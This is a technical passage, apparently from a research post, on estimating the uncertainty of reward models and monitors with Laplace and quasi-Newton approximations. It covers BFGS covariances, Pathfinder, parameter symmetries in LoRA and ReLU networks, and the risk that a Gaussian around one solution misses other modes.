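Reward models usually train on minibatches, small random samples of the comparisons, which adds noise to y. Suppose a step of length 1 along b should change the gradient by 0.01, but the difference between two minibatches adds an error of 0.05. The measured change is then 0.06, and the estimated variance is 17 instead of 100. If the error is −0.05, the measured change is negative and the optimiser discards the pair. Discarding only the negative measurements biases the average curvature estimate upwards. Along a, where the true change is 100, the same noise is negligible.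 *Approximating Hessian matrices using Bayesian inference* (2022) instead treats the Hessian as an unknown and infers it from all the noisy pairs. It also keeps the eigenvalues between an upper limit and an arbitrary positive lower limit, and in a flat enough direction the lower limit determines the variance.

Forcing the variances to be positive can also hide a saddle point. If the second curvature is changed from 0.01 to −0.01, (0, 0) becomes a saddle and the loss falls away along b. The first step from (1, 1) hardly changes, yᵀs is still about 100, and B is the same to several decimal places. B therefore gives an ordinary variance of 1 along b, whereas an exact Hessian would have a negative eigenvalue, which would show that training had not reached a minimum and in which direction to continue.

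### Where people have used it

Statisticians disagree about whether to use B for standard errors. Breuer (2022), in *For a better usage of BFGS for MLE*, proposed that the Python library statsmodels should return it instead of computing the Hessian again after the fit. A developer replied that in L-BFGS the approximation is "pretty bad" after only a few iterations or when the run starts at the optimum. Breuer answered that a Hessian computed by finite differences sometimes has no usable inverse, whereas BFGS always returns one. But a missing inverse can be a useful warning, as the saddle shows. Estima suggests moving the starting values away from the optimum to force a longer run and so improve the error bars.

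Geophysicists have used B at a much larger scale. Liu, Beller and colleagues (2020), in *Preconditioned BFGS-based Uncertainty Quantification in Elastic Full Waveform Inversion*, reconstructed the speed of seismic waves underground from simulated recordings. They kept every pair of s and y and wrote the covariance as the initial matrix plus a low-rank correction, with rank equal to the number of iterations. Their maps showed more uncertainty where the recordings gave less coverage, and resembled the map of actual errors. The resemblance supports the relative pattern of the uncertainty but doesn't test its absolute size.

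In *Bayesian inverse Navier–Stokes problems*, Kontogiannis, Elgersma and colleagues (2024) use BFGS to approximate the posterior covariance of the unknowns in a fluid flow, including the viscosity and the shape of the vessel. They apply it to magnetic resonance measurements of flow through a model of the aorta. They start the approximation from the prior covariance, but say the best starting point depends on the problem. They warn that a strongly nonlinear model can have several critical points, each giving a different Gaussian, and that the Gaussian may be inaccurate even locally.

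Other projects use a quasi-Newton method only to find the solution. *Bayesian Inverse Problems for EUV reflectometry with regularized JKO scheme* (2026) lists L-BFGS as one way to find the MAP estimate, but computes the covariance separately, from Hessian-vector products or finite differences. *Accelerating seismic inversion and uncertainty quantification with efficient high-rank Hessian approximations* (2025) approximates the Hessian at the starting model to speed up the search, then again at the MAP estimate to get the Laplace covariance.

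### Pathfinder

*Pathfinder* (Zhang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) uses the whole optimisation path instead of only its end. It runs L-BFGS from a random start and forms a Gaussian at every point along the path. Each Gaussian has covariance B, built from the last six pairs, and mean θ − Bg, the point a full quasi-Newton step would reach. Pathfinder then draws five samples from each Gaussian to estimate its evidence lower bound (ELBO), the average of the log posterior density minus the log density of the Gaussian. The better the Gaussian matches the posterior, the higher the ELBO. Pathfinder keeps the Gaussian with the highest estimate, which may come from well before the end of the path.

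Zhang and colleagues tested Pathfinder on 20 statistical models with reference posterior samples from long simulations. They measured error by how far each method's samples would have to move to match the reference samples. A standard method that fits a Gaussian with independent parameters had more than twice Pathfinder's median error on eight of the models, and on average it needed 48 times as many gradient evaluations.

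Other results in the paper support the two-curvature example. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the stopping tolerance from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻³ and cut the maximum number of iterations from 1,000 to 100, the error on three models rose more than eightfold, and no model improved. Some of the increase may come from runs that stopped too far from the solution, as well as from poor covariances. In a model of motorcycle crash data, L-BFGS stopped at points ranging from −40 to 20 along a nearly flat direction, and the covariances were poor. Choosing by ELBO can't help if every Gaussian on the path is too narrow. The ELBO also favours a narrow Gaussian that fits inside the posterior over a wide one that extends beyond it.

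Exact Laplace was clearly better than Pathfinder on a near-Gaussian posterior with 25 strongly correlated parameters, because six pairs cannot capture so many correlations. Using 60 pairs roughly halved the error of a single Pathfinder run. Pathfinder did better on a skewed posterior, and for two of the 20 models exact Laplace could not be computed because the Hessian had no inverse.

Pathfinder can also run several paths from different starts. It pools their samples and redraws from the pool, giving more weight to samples whose posterior density is high relative to their density under the Gaussian that produced them. In a basketball model with several modes, single runs got trapped in minor modes, and the median error was more than ten times that of the rival method. Using twenty paths reduced the error to about that of the rival method. But in a cancer model with 3,075 parameters and, by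 the paper's estimate, hundreds of important modes, the default starts mostly led to one mode near zero, and the predictions were poor.

### Other by-products of training

Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which do not build B, but other statistics from training can serve as a covariance. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) continues stochastic gradient descent around the solution and measures how the weights vary, which depends on the noise in the gradients as well as the curvature. In the example of correctness and length, the noise moves the weights only along (1, 1). SWAG's covariance, half diagonal and half low-rank, then gives the (1, −1) pair a third as much variance as the (1, 1) pair, when it should have 22 times as much.

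Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which can serve as a rough estimate of the curvature for that weight. IVON, a newer optimiser, resembles Adam but trains a variance for each weight along with its value. Both treat the weights as independent. In this example they give the two pairs the same width, as the diagonal Hessian did.

McInerney and Kallus (2024), in *Hessian-Free Laplace in Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid computing the covariance matrix. To find the variance of one response's score, they add to the training loss a small reward for raising that score, continue training, and measure how much the score changes. In the notation used here, they minimise L(θ) − λr_θ(x, y) for a small λ. The parameters shift by about λΣj, so the score rises by about λjᵀΣj, and dividing this rise by λ gives the variance of linearised Laplace. In their experiments, the method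 performs comparably to Laplace with exact and approximate Hessians.

They argue that the extra training takes little compute because a small λ puts the new optimum close to the old one. This is less true in flat directions. In the two-curvature example, b should move by 100λ. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, half the stability limit along a, covers only a tenth of that distance in 1,000 steps, so the estimated variance is about 10 instead of 100. A smaller λ does not help, because it shrinks the distance and the gradient in the same proportion. This method therefore also underestimates the largest variances if training stops early.

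### Reward models

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no language reward model that takes its covariance from a quasi-Newton optimiser. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) mentions Laplace-LoRA, probabilistic output heads and ensembles in its review of uncertainty in reward models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* trains its reward model in the ordinary way, then applies a Laplace approximation to a final layer of about 512 parameters.

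At that size a quasi-Newton covariance is of little use, because the exact Hessian has only 262,144 entries and a computer can invert it in a fraction of a second. The same is true for small linear monitors, even though scikit-learn fits logistic regression with L-BFGS by default. With 6 million LoRA weights the exact Hessian is too large to compute, but ten stored pairs can correct B in at most 20 directions. The initial matrix sets the variance in all the others, probably including those in which correctness and length cannot be distinguished using the training comparisons.

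## How do parameter symmetries distort the Gaussian?

When the training data don't constrain a direction in parameter space, the prior or the optimiser's initial matrix sets the variance along it. Some of these directions represent real uncertainty, such as how to weigh correctness against length. Others are parameter symmetries, and moving along them doesn't change the score of any input. The curvature at θ̂ is the same in both cases, so the Gaussian gives both the same width.

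### Permutations, rescalings and LoRA factors

Reordering a layer's h hidden units gives h! copies of the same solution. Each copy is a separate mode of the posterior, because reordering changes neither the likelihood nor the usual prior. A Gaussian around one copy gives the same predictions as a Gaussian around any other, so leaving out the others doesn't affect the predictions. Only the evidence needs correcting, by adding log h! to its logarithm, which is about 15 for ten units. This constant doesn't affect the choice of α, but it matters when comparing networks of different widths.

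Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so the equivalent settings form a curve. With one incoming and one outgoing weight, the curve is a hyperbola on which their product is constant. The training loss is the same everywhere on the curve.

LoRA has a larger family of symmetries. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

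BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A),

so the factors BR and R⁻¹A give the same fine-tuned model as B and A. R can reorder the adapter's r components, rescale them or mix them, and *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) concludes that the components have no intrinsic identity. R has r² free entries, so each adapted matrix has r² flat directions if both factors have full rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, that is 64 directions among 65,536 trainable weights. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) describes an optimiser whose updates do not depend on which pair of factors represents the matrix. The Laplace covariance does depend on it.

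A weight penalty removes only part of this freedom. It depends on the sizes of A and B, so it rules out most rescalings, but it doesn't change when R is a rotation. That leaves r(r − 1)/2 directions, or 28 for r = 8, in which the penalised loss is exactly constant. The true Hessian at a MAP estimate therefore has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. The usual formula, the GGN plus αI, is still invertible because it omits the second-derivative term that would cancel α, so it gives each of these directions a variance of 1/α.

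### Stepping off a curved valley

A reward model with three weights shows what the Gaussian does in such a valley:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁ · ReLU(w₂x₁ + w₃x₂).

Let x₁ stand for correctness and x₂ for flattery, which appears in none of the training responses. The data are about 500 comparisons between a response with x₁ = 1 and one with x₁ = 0, and annotators prefer the correct response 73% of the time. The product w₁w₂ therefore settles near 1. Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) ≈ 0.197, which gives a total training precision of 100. With α = 1, the GGN plus prior is

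H = 100vvᵀ + I, where v = (w₂, w₁, 0).

At the weights (1, 1, 0), the curvature is 201 along (1, 1, 0), the direction in which the product changes fastest. It is 1 along (1, −1, 0), which is tangent to the valley, and along w₃.

The Gaussian's standard deviation along the tangent is therefore 1. A step of that length leads to about (1.71, 0.29, 0), where the product is 0.5 instead of 1 because the valley curves away from the tangent. L rises by about 14, whereas the Gaussian implies a rise of 0.5. The score of a correct response, averaged over many samples from the Gaussian, is about 0.56.

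This is why sampled Laplace underfits, meaning that the sampled networks no longer fit the data that θ̂ fitted. A network with thousands of hidden units has thousands of such valleys, and each sample falls outside all of them.

Linearised Laplace avoids the problem. For a correct response without flattery, the gradient j is (1, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the tangent, so uncertainty along the tangent adds nothing to the variance of the score. The score's standard deviation is 0.10, which comes entirely from real uncertainty about the product.

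### One function, several error bars

Linearised Laplace still depends on which of the equivalent settings training returns. The balanced weights (1, 1, 0) and the unbalanced weights (10, 0.1, 0) compute the same function, and both give a score of 1 to a response that is correct and flattering (x₁ = x₂ = 1). But the gradient of that score is (1, 1, 1) at the balanced weights and (0.1, 10, 10) at the unbalanced ones. Since w₃ has variance 1 in both cases, the score's standard deviation is 1 at the balanced weights and 10 at the unbalanced ones.

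For a correct response without flattery, the standard deviation is 0.10 at both settings. Rescaling changes both the gradients and the data's curvature, and these changes cancel, but the prior term αI stays fixed. The Gaussian is therefore distorted in the directions where the prior sets its width, which are the directions where a developer hopes to use it to find alternative solutions.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling can turn any minimum of a ReLU network, provided its Hessian is non-zero, into an equivalent one whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen value. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. They were challenging the idea that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, which can't hold for these measures of flatness if the same function can have either kind of minimum. In the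 example, the largest curvature from the data is 200 at the balanced weights and 10,001 at the unbalanced ones, yet the sharper minimum has the wider error bar for the flattering response.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) corrects the comparison by multiplying a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. Here the curvature with respect to w₂ rises from 100 to 10,000 while w₂² falls from 1 to 0.01, so their product stays at 100. The measure makes flatness comparable between equivalent networks but does not provide a covariance.

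A prior favours the balanced weights. The penalty (α/2)‖θ‖² is 1 at (1, 1, 0) and 50 at (10, 0.1, 0), so training that fully minimised the penalised loss would end near the balanced setting. Linearised Laplace is reasonable there. It gives a standard deviation of 1 for the flattering response, while integrating over the whole valley gives about 1.2 if we ignore the ReLU's cut-off at zero.

This fix works only if training uses that penalty for long enough, and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without one. When there is no penalty, gradient descent with small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so any initial imbalance remains. LoRA training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, which is far from balanced. Samplawski and colleagues describe Laplace-LoRA as putting the same prior variance on every entry of A and B, so the result depends on how training divided the scale between the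 two factors. Balancing the weights also doesn't help sampled Laplace, which failed even at the balanced point (1, 1, 0).

### Kernel and image

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) explains the underfitting by splitting the directions at θ̂ into two subspaces. The image of the GGN contains the directions that change the training predictions. In the kernel, the data add no curvature, so all the variance comes from the prior. Any sample from the Gaussian is θ̂ plus a step in the image and a step in the kernel.

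A kernel step of any length leaves every training prediction unchanged in the linearised model, but only very short steps do so in the real network, as the curved valley showed. Using the GGN's covariance with the real network therefore adds errors that grow with the size of the kernel. To test this, Roy and colleagues shrank the kernel by adding training data while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and sampled Laplace underfitted less.

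Their remedy takes many short random steps instead of one long one and recomputes the GGN after each, so the permitted directions turn with the valley. This is a diffusion, or random walk, through parameter space, and linearised Laplace corresponds to taking one step of it. The version they tested moves only in image directions and predicts with the real network. They compared it with the other methods on small image classifiers, with 44,000 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 270,000 for CIFAR-10. All three datasets have ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

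| Test accuracy | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Sampled Laplace did better on CIFAR-10 partly because Roy and colleagues used a large α there. They did this to get meaningful samples, but a large α also shrinks the uncertainty. They used the same α for all three methods, so tuning it for each one might narrow the gap between linearised Laplace and the diffusion.

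They also measured how well uncertainty separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a network trained on digits and shown clothing, the diffusion scored 0.91, linearised Laplace 0.76 and sampled Laplace 0.50. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, the diffusion and linearised Laplace scored almost the same, 0.86 and 0.85.

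This remedy is a problem for reward models because the kernel contains more than symmetries. Roy and colleagues treat two settings as equivalent if a continuous path joins them along which the training predictions stay the same. In the three-weight example, the kernel contains both the valley's tangent and w₃. Moving along the valley changes no score, but raising w₃ produces a reward model that rewards flattery. A diffusion confined to the image never changes w₃, so it would give the flattering response a standard deviation of about 0.10, the same as for a response like those in training. Roy and colleagues also describe a diffusion within the kernel, which would vary w₃.

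The diffusion takes a constant factor longer than ordinary Laplace, and its invariance requires the full GGN. Diagonal and block-diagonal approximations break this invariance. In the example, a diagonal covariance gives a correct, unflattering response a standard deviation of 0.14 at the balanced weights and 0.12 at the unbalanced ones, so even a training response no longer has a single error bar. Laplace-LoRA's separate blocks for A and B have the same defect, because moving along a LoRA symmetry changes both factors. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* deliberately breaks the symmetry with a diagonal posterior, which picks out preferred components that the method then keeps or prunes.

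### Separate priors and curved paths

*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related symmetry. Normalisation layers bring a network's internal signals to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a positive constant doesn't change the output. Shrinking those weights therefore always lowers the penalty without affecting the fit, so the penalised loss has no minimum and there is no MAP estimate to expand around.

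They recommend two changes. One is to keep the linearised model built at θ̂ but find that model's own minimum, which does exist, and use the weights there when choosing α by the evidence. The other is to give each group of normalised weights its own α. They prove that the two changes together make the error bars independent of the weights' scale.

Using the linearised model's minimum reduced the test loss from 0.57 to 0.19 on a 23-million-parameter image classifier with normalisation layers, and a simplified version reduced it to 0.11. Separate values of α made little difference on this classifier but gave a large improvement on a network that reconstructs images.

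The proof covers normalised weights, but the same algebra applies to rescaling a whole ReLU layer. In the three-weight example, w₁ forms one layer and w₂ and w₃ form the other. The table gives the linearised standard deviation for the correct, flattering response at three equivalent settings.

| Choice of α | (0.1, 10, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (10, 0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 10 |
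| One value, chosen by the evidence | 1.0 | 1.4 | 100 |
| One value per layer, chosen by the evidence | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Tuning a single α makes the unbalanced case worse. At (10, 0.1, 0), because w₁ is large, maximizing the evidence gives α = 0.01, a wide prior that raises the variance of w₃ to 100. With a separate α for each layer, maximizing the evidence gives 0.005 for w₁ and 50 for w₂ and w₃, and the narrower prior on w₃ exactly offsets the larger w₁.

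This does not cover every symmetry. In a wider ReLU layer, each hidden unit can have its own scale, so full invariance would require a separate α for each unit. In LoRA, using one α for A and another for B handles rotations and uniform rescaling, but not an R that stretches some components more than others.

*Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz et al., 2023) corrects the samples instead. It draws a step from the ordinary Gaussian but uses it as the initial velocity of a curved path from θ̂. The path follows a measure of distance that makes movement longer when it changes the loss than when it keeps the loss constant. The path bends as the slope changes, so the sample tends to end where the loss is low.

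A small network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits had an accuracy of 95.0% without a Laplace approximation. Its accuracy was 88.7% with sampled Laplace, 94.9% with linearised Laplace and 96.7% with the Riemannian version. The Riemannian version was also less sensitive to the choice of α, but each sample requires solving a differential equation, which takes more computation as the dataset and the number of parameters grow.

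The curved path restores the fit to the training data, but equivalent networks can still give different uncertainty estimates, because the initial velocity still comes from the Gaussian at θ̂ and the measure of distance still depends on the scale of the weights. Starting from (10, 0.1, 0), a step in w₃ meets almost no slope, so the flattering response would still have a standard deviation of roughly 10. Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2023) found in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* that the approximation of Bergamin and colleagues is also too narrow and stays biased even with unlimited data. They derive two variants that become exact in that limit.

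### Minima without curvature

Symmetry can also produce a minimum where the data contribute no curvature. Suppose the best contribution the hidden unit in the example can make to every training score is zero. If we drop the ReLU for simplicity, the training loss might be 100(w₁w₂)². This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. A weight penalty favours the origin, where every second derivative of the training loss is zero.

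With α = 1, the Gaussian at the origin is the prior. It implies that L rises by 1 at w₁ = w₂ = 1, but L actually rises by 101. Sampled Laplace would therefore bring the useless unit back at full strength. Linearised Laplace errs in the opposite direction, giving the unit's contribution no variance on any input because all the gradients are zero at the origin. The true posterior allows w₁ to be well away from zero as long as w₂ is close to zero, and leaves w₃ free. For a response that is flattering but not correct, the unit's contribution is w₁w₃, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5 under this posterior.

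Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models of this kind. In an ordinary model with k parameters, the evidence shrinks relative to the best fit as n^(−k/2), where n is the number of examples. In a singular model it shrinks as n^(−λ), apart from powers of log n. The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the region of low loss contracts as the permitted loss falls.

For the loss n(w₁w₂)², λ is ½, and the evidence has an extra factor of log n. An ordinary two-parameter model would have λ = 1, and the Gaussian at the origin implies λ = 0. The theory therefore corrects the estimate of the evidence, but λ is a single number for the whole model and doesn't provide an error bar for a particular response.

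LoRA can have the same problem. If a task needs fewer than r components, a weight penalty pushes the surplus components towards such a point.

### Offsets and shaping in the reward

Rewards also have invariances that don't depend on the network computing them. Adding a constant to every score leaves comparisons unchanged, and because reward-model data normally compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. This offset is not strictly a parameter symmetry, because the scores change, but its variance still comes only from the prior and from whatever the network's structure ties it to.

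An uncertain offset can make the variance of an absolute score useless for telling which responses are doubtful. Suppose the offset for a prompt has a standard deviation of 3. A response whose own independent uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.2 then has a total standard deviation of 3.01, and a response whose own is 1 has a total of 3.16. Subtracting the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt removes the offset. Monitors have no such free offset, because their labels apply to single inputs and so determine the absolute level of the score.

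Rewards for individual steps have a further freedom, called potential shaping. Assign a number Φ to each intermediate state, then add to each step's reward the Φ of the state it reaches and subtract the Φ of the state it leaves. Over a whole response the additions cancel, apart from the values at the two ends. For example, step rewards of 1 and 1 have the same total as 3 and −1. Comparisons of whole responses cannot distinguish the two, so a Gaussian may show great uncertainty about each step and almost none about the total. (With discounted future rewards, the Φ of the state reached is multiplied by the discount factor.)

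Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinite data. They characterise this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including comparisons, and examine its effect on later uses of the reward. An ambiguity is harmless if it doesn't affect the later use. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling selects, but it can change which responses are rejected by a rule that requires a score of at least zero. The ambiguity between correctness and length does change which response best-of-n sampling selects, and subtracting a reference score does not remove it.

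## Can a Gaussian around one solution reveal a minor mode?

In the example of correctness and length, the Gaussian revealed the alternatives because they lay around the same minimum, along a direction in which the data added no curvature. But another solution may lie in a separate basin, behind a ridge of high loss. The Laplace covariance depends only on derivatives at θ̂, so that solution cannot affect it.

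### Two posteriors with the same Gaussian

Suppose a model with one parameter gives every training input the score θ² and every test input the score θ, perhaps because a training input's signal passes through the same weight twice. The training target is a score of 1, with a precision of 100, so the training loss is 50(θ² − 1)². The loss is zero at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and rises to 50 at θ = 0.

The second derivative of the loss is 200(3θ² − 1), which is 400 at θ = 1. The Gaussian there has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the other solution lies 40 standard deviations away. A sample would have to fall 20 standard deviations below the mean to reach the top of the ridge, and the chance of that is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹.

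Replacing the training score θ² with θ|θ| leaves the loss unchanged for positive θ. For negative θ, the training score becomes −θ² and the loss becomes 50(θ² + 1)², so the second solution disappears. Since the two losses differ only for negative θ, all their derivatives agree at θ = 1. The Laplace approximation therefore gives both models the same Gaussian, which is accurate for θ|θ| but misses the second solution for θ². Using third and fourth derivatives would not distinguish the models either. A quasi-Newton optimiser that starts at θ = 2 and reaches 1 without crossing zero would also fail to distinguish them, because it uses the same gradients in both models and builds the same B.

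How much the Gaussian misses depends on the prior. A prior centred on zero makes the two solutions equally probable. In fine-tuning, a developer might prefer a prior centred on the pretrained value of the weight, say 0.5, with α = 1. The penalty (θ − 0.5)²/2 is then 0.125 at θ = 1 and 1.125 at θ = −1. The two humps of the posterior have almost the same width, so the minor mode at −1 holds e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 times as much probability as the mode at 1, or about 27% of the total.

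The test score has a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of about 0.89 under the full posterior, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 under the Gaussian. If the test score is the difference in reward between two responses, the Gaussian gives a 73% chance that annotators prefer the first, while the full posterior gives 61%.

Reversing the sign of θ leaves every training score unchanged but turns a test score of 1 into −1. It therefore isn't a parameter symmetry like permuting a network's units, and θ = −1 is a distinct solution. The training data leave the sign of θ open, just as they left open the choice between correctness and length. Here, though, the data add a curvature of 400 in the only direction, so a developer who searched for flat directions as a warning would find none.

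### The height and the mass of a mode

The two humps in this example have the same width, so the taller one also holds more probability. When the widths differ, the Laplace evidence, which earlier served to choose α, gives an estimate of each mode's mass. In the form that Daxberger and colleagues give, applied to the mode at θₖ with covariance Σₖ,

mass ≈ e^(−L(θₖ)) × (2π)^(D/2) × √det Σₖ,

where D is the number of parameters. The first factor is the height of the peak, up to a constant that all modes share, and the determinant measures its volume.

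Suppose one peak is 20 times lower than another but twice as wide in ten directions, and the widths in all other directions are equal. The lower peak has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume, so it holds 1,024/20 ≈ 51 times the mass, or 98% of the total. Its loss, summed over the whole training set, is higher by only log 20 ≈ 3.0. With the 62,000 comparisons in *RewardUQ*'s main training set, the difference is about 0.00005 per comparison, too small to notice on a training curve.

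An optimiser that always found the lowest loss would stop at the taller peak, and a Gaussian fitted there would describe only 2% of the posterior. Gradient descent settles in whichever basin it starts in, so it may also return this minor mode.

The formula can only compare solutions that somebody has already found. If a second training run finds another solution, a developer can use the formula to estimate the ratio of the two masses. In the θ² example this gives the correct 27%. For a large network the result is fragile, because errors multiply across directions. Overestimating one mode's width by 10% in each of 1,000 directions changes the ratio by a factor of about 10⁴¹.

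### Checking the Gaussian with its own samples

Statisticians often check an approximation by importance sampling. They draw samples from the Gaussian and weight each one by its posterior density divided by its density under the Gaussian, as Pathfinder does. The weights are all equal if the Gaussian matches the posterior, but a few become enormous if the posterior has much heavier tails. The Pareto k diagnostic fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights and reports its shape parameter k. Statisticians commonly treat the weighted samples as reliable when k is below 0.7.

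In the θ² example, samples within three standard deviations of the mean have weights between about 0.5 and 1.9 times the weight at the centre. With 1,000 samples, k is roughly 0.4, so the Gaussian passes. A sample at θ = −1 would have a weight of about e⁸⁰⁰ and would make the Gaussian fail, but no sample lands there. The Gaussian passes with the same k in the θ|θ| model, because all the samples are positive and the two posteriors have the same shape for positive θ.

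A high k can show that the Gaussian has the wrong shape around θ̂, for instance because it extends beyond a curved valley. If the Gaussian drew no samples from another mode, k can be low even though that mode exists.

Drawing from a wider Gaussian helps when there is only one parameter. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.05, about one sample in 185 would land within 0.05 of θ = −1. But if ten parameters each had to land that close to their values in the other solution, only about one sample in 5 × 10²² would succeed.

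### Independent runs of real networks

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested how varied real networks are around a single solution. They trained image classifiers several times from different random starts, then generated more networks around individual solutions in four ways: stepping in random directions, switching off random units (dropout), and sampling from two kinds of Gaussian, one with independent parameters and one with a low-rank covariance. They compared the networks by their predictions, so permuted copies would not count as different.

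The networks sampled around one solution made predictions similar to that solution's. Networks from independent runs disagreed on more images at the same accuracy, and the gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of the classes. They measured how far the predictions of a group of networks diverged from the group's average, where zero means all the predictions are identical.

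| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Successive points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

The low-rank Gaussian produced less than a quarter of the divergence seen between independent runs. Fort and colleagues built both Gaussians from the movement of the weights late in training, much as SWAG does, so this result does not quite test the Laplace approximation. Such a Gaussian is narrow in flat directions, where a Laplace Gaussian keeps the full width of the prior, so Laplace might have produced more divergence. The steps in random directions, which did not depend on the movement of the weights, still produced well under half the divergence of independent runs.

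Monitors often face inputs unlike their training data, where the choice of solution can matter a great deal. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained image classifiers from several random seeds and used each one to detect unfamiliar images. Five runs of one architecture had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46% on ordinary images. But with a detection method called RankFeat, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across five runs. With a simpler detector based on the classifier's confidence, the range was narrower, from 56% to 61% on one set of images.

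### Why one mode can be enough for calibration

Researchers disagree about how serious this limitation is. Malmström, Skog and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks*, criticise the approximation because it describes only the neighbourhood of one solution and cannot represent several modes. Daxberger and colleagues say it is a misconception that a local method must perform worse than its rivals, and their extensive experiments found Laplace competitive with those rivals.

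The θ² example shows how both can be right. For an input like those in training, the score is θ², which is 1 at both solutions. The Gaussian and the full posterior both give this score a standard deviation of 0.10. A developer who checked the error bars on held-out data of the same kind would find them accurate, even though the Gaussian misses 27% of the posterior. Solutions that fit the same data well make similar predictions on similar data, so leaving one out does little harm there.

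This may be why Yang and colleagues got good calibration from a Gaussian around a single solution. But best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour unusual responses, which another solution might score differently. A reward model's good calibration on ordinary comparisons is therefore only weak evidence that its scores for those responses are reliable.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

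The modes may also be less separate than they look. In 2018, two research groups found that curved paths of low loss connect independently trained networks. Straight lines between such networks usually cross a ridge. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that a straight path typically stays at low loss only if the networks shared the early part of their training or if the units of one are reordered to match the other's. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise notes that straight connections often emerge once researchers account for symmetries. Some ridges therefore separate a solution from a reordered copy of a nearby solution.

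A path of constant loss can join solutions that behave differently. Fort and colleagues built a low-loss path between two independently trained image classifiers. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions changed from those of one network to those of the other.

A Gaussian around one solution may fail to reveal another even when a path of zero loss connects them. We can add a second parameter to the earlier example, so that training inputs score a² + b² and test inputs score a. The training loss is then 50(a² + b² − 1)², and the solutions form a circle. A half-circle of zero loss joins (1, 0) to (−1, 0), where the test score has the opposite sign.

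At (1, 0) the data add a curvature of 400 along a and none along b. With α = 1 and a prior centred on zero, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 along b, the direction in which the path starts. But a small step along b does not change the test score, so linearised Laplace gives that score a standard deviation of 0.05. The true value is about 0.71, because the posterior covers the whole circle evenly. Sampled Laplace draws points off the circle, as it did off the curved valley, and a step of one standard deviation along b raises the training loss from 0 to 50.

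### Reward models from one pretrained start

Most of these findings come from networks trained from scratch, but developers usually fine-tune reward models from pretrained language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to combine trained models, says that starting from the same pretrained model is the most important factor in connecting their solutions.

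Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, rely on this for reward models. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and then average the weights into one model. Averaging would fail if a ridge lay between the models. To check for one, they took pairs of reward models trained to judge summaries and tested models on the straight line between their weights, using 92,000 comparisons of summaries unlike those in training. The accuracy of each model in between was at least the weighted average of the accuracies of the two original models. Ramé and colleagues say this does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random start.

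The test could miss a loss that rises somewhat, because accuracy depends only on which summary scores higher. Sharing a basin also did not make the models the same function, since averaging them would not have helped if they were.

Averaging the weights can hide a minority solution. In a simplified model that Ramé and colleagues analyse, a feature that a share p of the runs learn gets weight p if we average the scores, but p² if we average the weights. A feature that only 10% of the runs learn then gets a weight of 0.1 with averaged scores and 0.01 with averaged weights. This reduction is useful if the rare feature is noise, but if 90% of the runs learned length and 10% learned correctness, it would suppress the feature that the developer wanted.

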